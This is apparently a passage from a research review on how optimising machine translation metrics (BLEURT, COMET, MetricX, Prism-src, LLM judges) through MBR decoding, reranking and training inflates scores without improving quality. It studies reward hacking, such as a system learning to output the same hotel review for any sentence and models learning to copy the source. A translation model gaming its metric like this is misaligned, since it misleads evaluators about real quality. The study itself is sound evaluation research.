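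Kanojia and colleagues then changed the selection rule to rely mainly on MetricX-24, with a penalty for the wrong language, which removed all the flagged documents. Human raters later graded the chosen translations on a scale from 0 to 100. When the rule picked a translation by a leading general-purpose model, the grades were within two points of the strongest contest entries. When it picked one by a smaller, openly available translation model, they were 14 to 17 points lower. The strong entries got about the same grades on both groups of documents, so the drop came from the choice of translation rather than from differences between the documents.

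### The metric's best output as a pseudo-reference

Deutsch and colleagues then tested how far a reference-free score measures only similarity to the metric's own best output. For Prism-src, they used its beam search translations as pseudo-references. They measured each contest entry's similarity to these translations with BERTScore, which matches words by meaning as well as spelling, and calculated how closely the similarity scores correlated with the entries' Prism-src scores. They repeated this for COMET-QE and QuestEval, and with other measures of similarity. One of these, QAEval in the table, compares two summaries by asking questions about one and answering them from the other.

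| Metric | Measure that agreed best | Average correlation | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prism-src | BERTScore | 0.95 | BLEURT 0.86, BLEU 0.85 |
| COMET-QE | BERTScore | 0.92 | BLEU 0.88, BLEURT 0.83 |
| QuestEval | QAEval | 0.88 | ROUGE-2 0.84, BERTScore 0.74 |

One could thus predict Prism-src's scores quite accurately without knowing its formula, by treating its own translations as the correct answers. Deutsch and colleagues describe the two procedures as roughly equivalent, but how closely they agree depends on the measure used to compare translations. From French to German, for example, the correlation was 0.82 with BERTScore but only 0.16 with BLEURT.

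The correlations could be high just because both numbers track quality. A good system should get a good Prism-src score, and its output should also resemble a reasonable translation, even one that a machine wrote.

We can test this with human ratings. If two scores had only quality in common, and the relationships were roughly linear, the correlation between them would be the product of their separate correlations with quality, so it could not be higher than either one. *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation* (Agrawal, Foster and colleagues, 2021) lists Prism-src's correlation with human ratings for the same contest. From English to Czech, it is 0.87, while Prism-src's correlation with similarity to the pseudo-reference is 1.00 after rounding. The correlation with similarity is higher in 13 of the 16 language pairs that the two papers share. The biggest gap is from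 French to German, where the correlation is 0.27 with human ratings and 0.82 with similarity.

Agrawal and colleagues left out a few entries with extreme human ratings, which makes some of these comparisons uneven, but the gap is in the same direction in all five shared language pairs where they left none out. Human ratings are also imperfect measures of quality, though averages over many sentences should be fairly reliable. Similarity to the maximiser predicts the score better than quality does, so quality doesn't seem to fully explain why similar outputs score well. The score probably also reflects the tendencies of the metric's own model.

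### When a system is better than the pseudo-reference

A translation that improves on the pseudo-reference must differ from it, and that difference lowers the translation's score. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that a metric's scores will be misleading for systems better than the metric's own model. A small invented example suggests that this conclusion is true in one sense but too strong in another.

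In a hypothetical test of 100 ambiguous words like *Kater*, each word has one right and one wrong translation, and the pseudo-reference gets 70 of them right. A system earns a point whenever it makes the same choice as the pseudo-reference, right or wrong. Systems A and B make mistakes that are independent of the pseudo-reference's. The "similar" system shares most of the pseudo-reference's mistakes, perhaps because its developers trained it on the same data.

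| Translation | Words right | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-reference itself | 70 | 100 |
| Similar system | 75 | 85 |
| System A | 80 | 62 |
| System B | 90 | 66 |
| Perfect human translation | 100 | 70 |

System B is right about 27 of the 30 words that the pseudo-reference gets wrong, and it loses a point for each one, which is the penalty Deutsch and colleagues describe. But B finishes ahead of A because it agrees with the pseudo-reference more often on the other 70 words. A system that gets a share *q* of the words right, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the pseudo-reference's, matches the pseudo-reference on a share 0.3 + 0.4*q of them. That share rises with *q* until the translation is perfect.

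A mediocre pseudo-reference can correctly rank systems that are much better than it is, as long as it is right more than half the time and their mistakes are unrelated to its own. The ranking fails when some systems share its mistakes and others don't. The system similar to the pseudo-reference scores higher than A, B and the perfect human translation, although it is the worst of the four. This would also explain why so many machine outputs scored above the human references on Prism-src and QuestEval.

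### Did the bias distort the rankings?

Agrawal and colleagues, who had studied Prism-src a year earlier, raised the circularity problem themselves, asking why a model that scores translations reliably shouldn't be used to write better ones. They replied that a model might rank other systems' translations correctly even if its own are worse, and their experiments support this. They built a larger version of Prism-src with 1.8 billion parameters. Its own translations ranked around the middle of the contest entries on BLEU for most of the language pairs they checked, yet it was about as good a metric as BLEU. Human raters had found a clear difference between the two entries in 885 pairs. The model's scores showed a clear difference in the same direction for 88 per cent of these pairs, compared with 87 per cent for BLEU.

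Agrawal and colleagues also tested whether the metric favours translations that resemble the model's own. For each of several language pairs, they used BLEU to find the entry closest to the model's translations and the entry furthest from them, then compared the metric's ranking of the two with the human ranking. A biased metric should rank the closest entry too high and the furthest too low. The metric ranked both kinds of entry sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and they found no evidence of a strong bias.

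This seems to contradict Deutsch and colleagues. They address this by arguing that their high correlations prove the bias exists, and that the earlier study only failed to find that it harmed the rankings. That is a fair reading, and it fits the invented example, where the metric can depend heavily on similarity to its own output and still put A and B in the right order. The earlier test was also unlikely to reveal harm. It covered only two entries per language pair, and Agrawal and colleagues found that their model's translations were unusually far from nearly everyone else's, which they suggest may explain the lack of bias. Thompson and Post also didn't publish Prism-src until 2020, after the contest, so the 2019 entrants couldn't have tuned their systems to it.

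The pseudo-references that Kanojia and colleagues made offer a better test, because one contestant, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, wrote 23 per cent of them. The researchers ranked contest entries by their similarity to the pseudo-references, using chrF, which counts shared runs of characters. On the documents that also had a fresh human translation, they ranked 30 entries against each type of reference and compared both rankings with the human ratings. The agreement was 0.83 with pseudo-references and 0.82 with human references, on a scale where 1 means that every pair of entries is in the right order. Both rankings put about 91 per cent of pairs in the right order.

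By this measure, the pseudo-references worked as well as human ones. But GPT-5.5 got the highest chrF score against the pseudo-references and came only eighth with the human raters. An average over 30 entries can easily hide such an error, since moving one entry changes few of the 435 pairs. For a developer who wants to know which system is best, this could be the most important error.

### The ceiling on human references

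An overlap metric penalizes a system's output for differing from a human reference even when the output is better, just as it does with a pseudo-reference. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) makes the related point that a reference is only one possible translation, so comparing with it can confuse quality with similarity to one person's wording.

For years this hardly mattered, because the human translation was nearly always better than the machine's. Deutsch and colleagues assumed that it was "very likely" better. Thompson and Post's results suggest why a reference was useful then. They compared Prism-src with a version of the metric that uses a human reference instead of the source. The reference version was clearly better in every language pair except German to Czech, the only pair in which their model translated better than the best contest entry. They infer that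 the reference helped the metric to assess systems stronger than its own model. One exception isn't much evidence, but it is what we'd expect if a metric without references is less reliable on text that is better than it can produce.

Machine translation has since caught up with the human references. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined contests in which experts marked errors in both the references and the machine translations. A human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024, when the two English-to-German references ranked sixth and ninth of 19. Across the three years, 19 to 87 per cent of reference passages contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair.

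This weakens the case against reference-free metrics, since human text is no longer a safe upper limit for some languages. In the example with 100 ambiguous words, a human reference with 90 right would also rank A below B and would give a perfect translation only 90 points. But the two kinds of standard still aren't equivalent. A system has no access to the human reference while it writes, so it can't search for text that matches it. A machine's mistakes are also probably more like another machine's than a human translator's.

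### Whether references still help

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested 48 metrics. For 14 language pairs with human references, they measured how well each metric agreed with human raters about which translation systems were better, taking into account how certain each comparison was. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1, and a metric whose scores were assigned without using the translations would get about 0.5.

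Several teams entered two versions of a metric, one that uses references and one that doesn't. TASER prompts OpenAI's o3 model to assess a translation. MetricX-25 is a learned metric that Google built on one of its language models. COMET22 and CometKiwi22 are related learned metrics, but they have different underlying models, so they are a less closely matched pair. The last column leaves out translation systems whose developers might have tuned them to a metric.

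| Metric | Reference | All systems | Without systems possibly tuned to metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASER | Yes | 0.846 | 0.840 |
| TASER | No | 0.833 | 0.836 |
| MetricX-25 | Yes | 0.727 | 0.749 |
| MetricX-25 | No | 0.681 | 0.747 |
| COMET22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| CometKiwi22 | No | 0.526 | 0.551 |

References helped every time, as the paper's subtitle says, but by varying amounts. For MetricX-25, the benefit was 0.046 with all the systems and almost nothing without the possibly tuned ones. This suggests that the reference helped mainly by protecting against systems already tuned to raise such scores, as Deutsch and colleagues would predict. But for the COMET pair, the benefit grew from 0.183 to 0.219 when those systems were left out. Leaving out systems also changes which comparisons remain, so the MetricX-25 result is only suggestive.

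OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1, given a simple prompt and no reference, scored 0.849 and tied for first place with the version of TASER that uses references. It did less well on individual passages, where the top three metrics, including chrF, all used references and were not trained on human ratings.

UvA-MT, the entry most like Prism-src, scored a translation by the average probability that an adjusted language model gave to its words. It got 0.466, the lowest result for comparing systems, and removing the possibly tuned systems lowered this to 0.374. Its developers had also entered the same model in the translation contest, so the metric was grading its own model's output. Prism-src's success on the 2019 contest entries evidently didn't carry over to UvA-MT, though one poor entry doesn't show that the whole approach fails.

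A reference also has to be good to be useful. Lavie and colleagues compared two groups of language pairs. In the first group, of five pairs, raters ranked the human reference alone at the top. In the second, of three, they ranked it only in the middle. chrF's agreement with the raters was 0.152 lower in the second group than in the first, while that of several language models working without references was more than 0.1 higher. The languages differ between the two groups, so reference quality may not be the only cause.

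### Use as a diagnostic tool

Deutsch and colleagues recommend that researchers keep using reference-free metrics to describe what a system does, but not treat the scores as goals to maximise. Some qualities, such as a summary's fluency or its faithfulness to the article, can be judged without a reference. For example, the probability that a language model gives a summary is a reasonable clue to its fluency, but if researchers tried to maximise that probability, the "most fluent" summariser would be the language model itself. Deutsch and colleagues advise spending money on human references when the aim is to show that one system is better than another.

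The advice about maximising has held up better than the advice about references. Lavie and colleagues also warn developers against judging a system with any metric used in its training. Kocmi and colleagues (2025) similarly cautioned that a preliminary automatic ranking of that year's translation contest might favour systems that used reranking or MBR decoding. The advice to buy references depends on the references being better than the systems' output, which is no longer certain for the strongest translation systems.

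Reference-free metrics also have problems when used diagnostically, for example to flag disastrous translations before anyone relies on them. Lavie and colleagues tested how well they flag translations that a human rater had graded below 10 out of 100. Some English-to-Serbian systems had written in the Latin alphabet when the task called for Cyrillic. On a measure that combines the share of bad translations caught with the share of flags that are correct, a second human rater scored 86 per cent for Serbian, while CometKiwi22 scored 55 per cent even at its best threshold.

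## Translations selected by a neural metric

Deutsch and colleagues found high-scoring translations but didn't have people rate them. Other researchers had people rate translations that scored highly on BLEURT and COMET, two widely used learned metrics. Professional translators found fewer errors in some of the highest-scoring translations than in ordinary machine output, but other translations with very high scores were nonsense.

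### How BLEURT and COMET are trained

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, started from BERT, a neural network that had already learned general patterns of language from large amounts of text. BERT reads a translation together with a human reference and turns the pair into a list of numbers, *v*. A final step calculates the predicted rating as a weighted sum, ŷ = W*v* + *b*. Training then adjusts all the weights, including BERT's own, to minimise the average squared error

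(1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²,

where N is the number of rated translations and yᵢ is the human rating of the *i*-th.

Human ratings were scarce, with only 5,360 available for one of the experiments, so Sellam and colleagues first trained the network on about 6.5 million artificial sentence pairs. They made the pairs by altering Wikipedia sentences, for example by dropping words or translating a sentence into another language and back. The network learned to predict several automatic signals for each pair, including its BLEU and ROUGE scores, so BLEURT is partly based on the older metrics.

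*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) also uses the source sentence. A multilingual network turns the source, the translation and the reference each into a list of numbers. COMET multiplies and subtracts these lists to bring out the differences, and a smaller network predicts the human rating from the result. The reference-free version leaves the reference out of the input. According to *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024), most of the ratings available for training such metrics are grades from 0 to 100 that annotators gave to translations in the WMT contests.

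Both metrics therefore learn to score translations from examples, nearly all of which are translations that earlier systems submitted to contests. Sellam and colleagues worried that a metric trained on ratings from 2015 might fail to tell the best systems of 2019 apart. Selecting outputs for their scores can move the text much further from the training examples than four years of ordinary progress would.

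### Why MBR decoding uses the system's own translations

BLEURT and the standard version of COMET need a reference, so developers use them for selection through MBR decoding, with its pseudo-references. These stand in for something the system can't know. The ideal choice for a source sentence *x* would be

y\* = argmax Σ P_human(r | x) · u(y, r),

where the sum runs over all possible translations *r*, P_human(r | x) is the probability that a human translator would write *r*, and u(y, r) is the metric's score for *y* with *r* as the reference. This rule picks the translation that would score best on average against the versions of many translators.

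P_human is unknown, so MBR decoding instead uses the probabilities that the translation model assigns to possible translations. There are too many translations to sum over, so the system draws samples from the model and averages over them, which gives the usual MBR formula. The formula doesn't include the probabilities explicitly because more probable translations appear more often among the samples. Human judgment then enters only indirectly, through the ratings used to train the metric and the translations used to train the model.

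A larger set of pseudo-references makes the average more reliable. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, kept 256 candidates for each sentence and chose among them with chrF. Increasing the number of pseudo-references from 4 to 256 raised BLEU from 21.2 to 23.3 and COMET from 73.6 to 75.7, although the selection used neither metric.

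### What professional translators found

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) provide the main evidence that optimising a learned metric can improve translations, in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*. For each test sentence, they drew 1,000 translations from a 375-million-parameter system and scored every one against every other, which takes a million BLEURT scores per sentence. They did the same with BLEU, chrF and another metric. Professional translators then marked errors using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which counts 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. The table gives some of the English-to-German results. A lower log probability means the translation is less probable under the translation model.

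| Translation | BLEU | BLEURT (newer version) | Log probability | MQM errors per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | −11.5 | 2.030 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | −11.2 | 1.855 |
| MBR with BLEURT, older version | 29.2 | 77.1 | −18.7 | 1.571 |
| MBR with BLEURT, newer version | 25.4 | 79.0 | −24.4 | 1.661 |
| Human translator | 31.5 | 75.6 | −38.0 | 0.388 |

MBR decoding with BLEURT reduced the error score by 18 to 23 per cent compared with beam search, a difference much too large to be due to chance. With the newer version of BLEURT, major errors in terminology or in wording that didn't suit the context fell from 151 to 98. The score also fell for German to English, from 0.345 to 0.272, but the beam search output was already nearly free of errors and the improvement was not clearly significant.

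Selecting translations with the newer version of BLEURT lowered BLEU by almost nine points, so a developer who relied on BLEU would have rejected the better translations. The model's own probabilities would also have favoured beam search's translations. Like Prism-src scores, these probabilities tend to be low for free rewording even when it is good, whereas BLEURT can score such rewording highly.

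The improvement looked larger in BLEURT scores than it was. The translations selected using BLEURT scored 79.0 on that metric, above the human translator's 75.6, but their error score was more than four times the human's. Someone who looked only at BLEURT would have concluded that the system now translated better than a professional.

*RMBR* (2022) offers some support for COMET as well. Three annotators ranked four methods' translations of 500 German sentences, and MBR decoding that used COMET to choose from 30 beam search candidates came first.

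Freitag and colleagues also found that selection could make translations worse. Professional translators graded the output from 0 to 6. MBR decoding with BLEURT raised the original system's grade from 4.47 to 4.67, but it lowered the grade of a weaker system with 93 million parameters from 4.31 to 3.55, even though that system's BLEURT score rose slightly. The weaker system's samples were probably too poor to serve as either candidates or references.

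The other failure came from reranking the stronger system's 1,000 samples with COMET-QE, which needs no reference. Translations chosen by two versions of the metric were graded 4.05 and 3.44, both below beam search. Some of the selected translations were unrelated to the source sentence. Freitag and colleagues suggest that a few such translations turn up in any large random sample, and that MBR decoding usually rejects them because they are unlike the rest. Reranking scores each candidate alone, so it cannot detect that difference.

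### Wrong years and misspelt names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used MBR decoding to look for flaws in COMET. They sampled 100 translations of each sentence, working between German and English, and compared those selected with COMET to those selected with chrF++, a variant of chrF. In one German sentence, a musician named Green leaves a band in 1970, three years after it formed. The translation selected with chrF++ was "Already three years after the foundation, Green left the band in 1970." The one selected with COMET was "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980." The second reads more naturally, but the year is wrong, even though most of the samples had the right numbers in such cases. Another translation selected with COMET changed President Tebboune's name to "Tebboene".

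Amrhein and Sennrich checked the numbers in all the selected translations and corrected by hand for false alarms, such as "15:00" for "3 pm". About 4.4 per cent of the numbers were wrong with BLEU and 4.6 per cent with chrF++. The figure was 7.2 per cent with a version of COMET trained on 0-to-100 grades and 16.6 per cent with one trained on MQM ratings. They didn't ask anyone to rate the translations as a whole, so COMET's selections may still have been better in other respects.

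To find the cause, Amrhein and Sennrich changed one detail in a correct human translation and measured how far its average COMET score against the same 100 samples fell. From German to English, replacing one digit lowered the score by 0.024, while replacing a noun with a different noun lowered it by 0.320. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence typically differed by 0.111, so slightly smoother wording could easily outweigh a wrong digit. The poor quality of the samples used as references was only part of the problem. When they altered a beam search translation and scored it against human references, a wrong digit still lowered the score by only 0.041, compared with 0.496 for a wrong noun.

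They then retrained COMET with about 61,000 extra examples that had wrong numbers or names and lower ratings, which reduced the weakness but didn't remove it. The retrained versions' correlation with human ratings of contest systems differed from the original's by at most 0.006 on average, so the usual test of a metric could hardly distinguish the original from a version with part of this flaw repaired. Beam search produces fewer wrong numbers and names, so these mistakes have little effect on the rankings of systems that use it.

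### Hotel reviews in place of translations

Training a translation system to raise its BLEURT score produced the strangest results. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) first trained systems on human translations in the usual way. They then switched to minimum risk training, a close relative of reinforcement learning, in which a metric scored 12 candidate translations of each source sentence against the human reference.

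In English-to-German translation, BLEURT rose by 15 per cent while BLEU fell practically to zero. The system translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, whatever their subject, as the same two sentences of a hotel review, and another 386 as a version that differed by one capital letter. Roughly translated, the first sentence says that the hotel's location was basically excellent and its staff largely obliging or, if need be, "helphelpful", and the second repeats the same points.

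Yan and colleagues call such an output a universal translation because it scores well against any reference. The review's BLEURT score was 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." For a rough comparison, one human translation scored about 0.76 against another in a study by Freitag and colleagues, which may have used a different version of BLEURT.

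Human references protect an evaluation only if the metric uses them. Training had a human reference for every sentence, but the collapse still happened. An overlap metric would score a hotel review near zero against an unrelated reference. In BLEURT, the reference is only part of the input to a network, and the network gives this particular review a high score whatever the reference is.

The subject of the review probably came from the translation system's training data, which contained many hotel reviews. The system could therefore produce such sentences easily, and BLEURT gave them high scores. A German-to-English system trained with BARTScore, which like Prism-src relies on a model's probabilities, collapsed in a different way and often wrote "Mallorca!" over and over.

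Training on BLEURT caused a collapse from English to German and from English to Chinese, but when the target language was English, the other learned metrics generally improved along with BLEURT. Training on COMET caused no collapse in any of the six directions, though BLEU fell each time. Yan and colleagues judged the systems with other metrics and by looking at the output, without formal human ratings, so they could have missed a flaw that all the metrics share.

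### How far the search can go

MBR decoding and reranking can only return a translation the system has already generated. Suppose the hotel review has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in any one sample for some news sentence. The chance that it appears among 1,000 samples is about one in a million, so BLEURT's inflated score for it almost never matters. If it did appear, averaging over pseudo-references probably wouldn't prevent it from being selected, because it scores well against all of them.

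In training, the system draws new candidates each round from a model that the previous round shifted towards higher scores. If each round doubled the probability of the hotel review, 30 rounds would take it from one in a billion to near certainty. Training can't directly reward a sentence that the system never generates, but it can reward sentences a little closer to it each time.

The experiments by Yan and colleagues fit this account. Early in the BLEURT training, scores on COMET and another learned metric rose too, and fell steeply only later. The metric used for training and the starting system stayed the same, so the fall came from the amount of optimisation. Mixing in ordinary training on human translations prevented the collapse, as it had for the summaries of Paulus and colleagues. Combining BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET also prevented it, because the hotel review would have needed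 a high score on both metrics.

Other methods search further than reranking without retraining the system. *Breeding Machine Translations* (2023) uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate translations and keeps the best-scoring ones. One aim is to find translations that score high on one metric and badly on another, and the paper notes that exploring a large range of candidates helps.

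The result depends on more than the number of candidates. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* used the reference-free metric CometKiwi22 to pick the highest-scoring of up to 1,024 translations by Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models. Four bilingual annotators graded 50 English-to-Japanese passages for each model size on a scale from 0 to 100.

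| Model size (billion parameters) | Single translation | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 | 69.4 | 74.6 |

Selection helped at every size, and the 7-billion model's selected translations did about as well as single translations from the 32-billion model. The human reference got 73.5, slightly less than the largest model's selected translations, but a one-point difference on 50 passages is weak evidence that the selected translations were better. The annotators graded only these two settings, so we can't tell from their grades whether selecting from fewer candidates would have worked even better. Across the six language pairs with plentiful training data, BLEU and chrF++ peaked at 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly.

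These results look very different from the failure of COMET-QE, although both studies used a reference-free metric and about 1,000 candidates. CometKiwi22 is newer, which may be part of the reason. The candidates also differed, because Freitag and colleagues sampled from everything their model could produce, while the Qwen2.5 study excluded the least probable words at each step. Excluding those words removes many of the worst translations before the metric scores them.

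The same study's results for Icelandic, which has much less training data, suggest that the quality of the candidates matters a lot. Qwen2.5 wrote poor Icelandic and sometimes switched to Chinese. For one sentence about the oversight of prisons, a single garbled Icelandic translation scored 0.30. The highest-scoring of 256 candidates was partly in Chinese and scored 0.41, and the highest-scoring of 1,024 was almost entirely in Chinese and scored 0.80. As the number of candidates grew, chrF++ scores fell for most model sizes, while scores from the learned metrics kept rising, including from those that used a human reference.

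Training on a reference-free metric can make such occasional errors systematic. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) report that language models trained to raise these scores learned to repeat the source sentence for some languages. On MetricX, which runs from −25 to 0, a Korean translation scored −2.36 when the task called for Chinese. The researchers changed the reward to give −25 to any output in the wrong language, and added a bonus for matching the words of the source without omitting any or inventing others. One model trained this way improved from 17.3 to 19.5 on a form of BLEU, computed against human references not used in training and averaged over the 1,414 language pairs tested.

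## Checking a metric-selected translation with a second metric

Developers who select translations with a metric know that its scores for those translations will be too high, so they usually evaluate with a different one. This works only if the second metric has different errors. In the Icelandic example, scores from several learned metrics rose together as the text turned into Chinese, so checking the translations selected with CometKiwi22 using any of the others would not have exposed the problem.

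### How shared errors inflate the second score

We can extend the best-of-100 model to two metrics. A candidate of true quality G gets G + E₁ from the metric that picks the winner and G + E₂ from the metric that checks it. As before, G and both errors have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors are unrelated to quality. The winner averages 1.77 in quality and 1.77 in E₁. If the correlation between the two errors is ρ, the winner's second error averages ρ × 1.77, so the second metric reports a gain of

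1.77 × (1 + ρ).

This produces the earlier figure of 2.66 for ρ = 0.5. With ρ = 1, the second metric gives 3.55, the same as the first.

We can't measure ρ without knowing the quality of each text, but the correlation between two metrics' scores is some evidence of the value of ρ. In this model, quality accounts for half the variance of each score, so the scores of two metrics with unrelated errors would have a correlation of 0.5. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* reports a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT on individual translations, which the model produces when ρ is 0.5. If quality accounted for only a quarter of the variance, ρ would have to be 0.67 to produce the same correlation. Some shared error is unsurprising, since most learned metrics have similar designs and training data.

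### MetricX and the human raters

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used human ratings to test the usual precaution of checking with a second metric. They drew 128 translations of each sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, and selected among them with more than a dozen metrics, using MBR decoding or reranking. They scored each set of selected translations with all the main metrics, averaging over 14 language pairs. They compared the results with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next word.

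On each metric, the translations selected with that metric scored highest. This is true by definition for reference-free metrics, but not for the others, because selection used pseudo-references and scoring used human references. The next-best scores usually went to translations selected with a closely related metric. On xCOMET-XXL, a large metric of the COMET family, greedy output scored 82.3 and the metric's own selections scored 89.9. Translations selected with two related metrics scored 86.4 and 86.6, while those selected with chrF scored only 82.6.

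Raters then used MQM to mark errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. The same rater marked every version of a passage. Like MQM, MetricX gives an error score, so lower is better in the first and last columns below. The metric scores cover all 14 language pairs, but the human scores cover only these six.

| Translations | MetricX | xCOMET-XXL | chrF | Human error score |
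|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | 1.58 | 82.3 | 57.2 | 1.52 |
| Selected by MetricX | 0.656 | 85.5 | 50.3 | 1.59 |
| Selected by MetricX-QE, the reference-free version | 0.899 | 84.4 | 49.3 | 1.77 |
| Selected by MetricX-QE and MetricX together | 0.662 | 85.6 | 50.7 | 1.53 |
| Selected by a wide mix of metrics | 1.09 | 85.2 | 57.4 | 1.27 |

Selecting translations with MetricX cut the metric's own error score by 58 per cent, but human raters found about as many errors as before. The xCOMET-XXL score also improved, although that metric was not used in the selection. Raters found significantly more errors in translations selected with MetricX-QE than in greedy output, but six other learned metrics scored the selected translations higher.

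xCOMET-XXL was also no help in choosing between methods. It scored MetricX's selections slightly above those of the wide mix, although people found 20 per cent fewer errors in the latter.

Selection changed the kinds of errors more than their total. With MetricX, errors of style, terminology and local convention fell from 0.43 to 0.30 and fluency errors hardly changed, but accuracy errors rose from 0.80 to 0.98. In one Chinese sentence, a seller says an item hasn't shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and xCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the seller doesn't "have it in stock yet". The rater marked 10 points of accuracy errors, equivalent to two major errors, but this translation scored better on MetricX than the accurate greedy version.

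Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding with MetricX is prone to this because the metric compares a candidate only with the pseudo-references, not with the source. A fluent mistake that appears in many samples then raises a candidate's score because the pseudo-references contain it too.

### Why selection had helped before

These results seem to contradict those of Freitag and colleagues, whose professional translators found fewer errors in translations selected with BLEURT. Kovacs and colleagues think the main difference is that translation systems have improved. In the earlier study, beam search output had about five times the human translator's error score. In the later study, Gemini's greedy output had a lower error score than the human reference in five of the six language pairs. That output was already fluent, so if the earlier gains came mostly from smoother wording, selecting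 translations with a metric had less room to improve them.

The best-of-100 model supports part of this explanation. Suppose the candidates' true quality varies half as much as before, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the metric's errors stay the same size. Selection then raises the metric score by 2.80 but true quality by only 0.56. A better translation system whose candidates are all fairly good could therefore produce nearly the same rise in the metric with much less benefit to readers. But the smaller variation in quality can't explain why MetricX-QE's selections were worse than greedy output. The errors would also have to depend on quality, as they would if the metric overrated fluent mistranslations in particular.

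*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* shows a similar decline in its human grades, with selection helping the two smallest models by far the most. The largest model also improved, however, so selecting with a single metric can still help a strong system. In the Gemini study, MetricX's selections also had fewer errors than greedy output from English to Hindi (0.70 against 0.95), but they had more from Chinese to English (3.15 against 2.56).

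Kovacs and colleagues also checked whether unfamiliar kinds of text, such as speech transcripts and social media posts, had made the metrics less accurate, and found no clear pattern. They couldn't test BLEURT directly because nobody had rated the translations it selected, but its agreement with the human ratings they did collect gave them no reason to expect much better results from it. Each translation had only one rater, and one model produced all the translations, so the exact size of the effect may differ for other systems.

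### Direct and indirect interference

*Adding Chocolate to Mint* defines metric interference broadly enough to cover the second metric. An ordinary evaluation calculates M(x, h(x), r), where h(x) is the system's output for the input x and r is a reference. Under interference, this becomes

M(x, h(x; M′), r),

because a metric M′ has influenced the output. M′ may be M itself or a different metric that shares M's errors. Evaluation with a second metric is safe only if the two metrics have nothing in common beyond their agreement with people, an assumption that the paper says researchers often leave unstated.

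To study indirect interference, the researchers trained copies of Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, to translate from English to Chinese. They trained each copy on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. They picked one set of examples at random and used a different reference-free metric to pick each of the other three.

| Training examples | BLEU | COMET22 | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
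|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.70 | 76.78 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| Chosen by CometKiwi | 26.16 | 79.28 | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| Chosen by xCOMET | 24.16 | 77.51 | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| Chosen by MetricX | 23.07 | 78.74 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX each give the best score to the model trained on the examples they selected. But by all five metrics, any of the three filters is better than choosing examples at random. There is therefore little doubt that filtering helps, though indirect interference makes it hard to say which filter is best. BLEU, which no filter used, gives some independent evidence for CometKiwi.

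Direct interference caused more disagreement, again in the English-to-Chinese results. The researchers took 20 candidates per sentence from Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised in translation, and chose among them by MBR decoding.

| Selected with | chrF | COMET22 | BLEURT | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy output, no selection | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 1.40 |
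| chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 86.76 | 1.42 |
| COMET22 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 1.29 |

Selecting with either COMET22 or BLEURT lowered the score on the other. In the other three language pairs the two metrics agreed, so a developer working in those languages would have seen no sign of a problem in either score. xCOMET and MetricX rate both selections above greedy output. The fall in chrF doesn't prove that the selected translations are worse, because the better translations that Freitag and colleagues found also shared fewer words with the reference. We can't tell from the scores alone whether readers would have preferred either selection.

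COMET22 and chrF also disagreed more often on individual sentences when selection was used. When the researchers replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a version ten times larger, without any selection, the two metrics moved in the same direction for more than 70 per cent of sentences. When they applied COMET22 selection to the smaller model, the figure was about 63 per cent, and in about a third of sentences COMET22 rose while chrF fell. Even sentences with no change in chrF gained almost two points of COMET22 on average. Without interference, a two-point difference between systems would normally mean that people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95 per cent of the time. Selection with BLEURT also inflated COMET22 relative to chrF, though by less.

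### Judges that are language models

LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade outputs, behaved like the learned metrics. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* used two models built for evaluation, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, to both select and grade Chinese-to-English translations. Selecting with Prometheus raised the average Prometheus grade from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET22 from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. InstructScore rated these selections slightly better than greedy output (−5.99 against −6.07), so a developer who used it to check Prometheus would have seen an improvement despite the drops in COMET22 and chrF.

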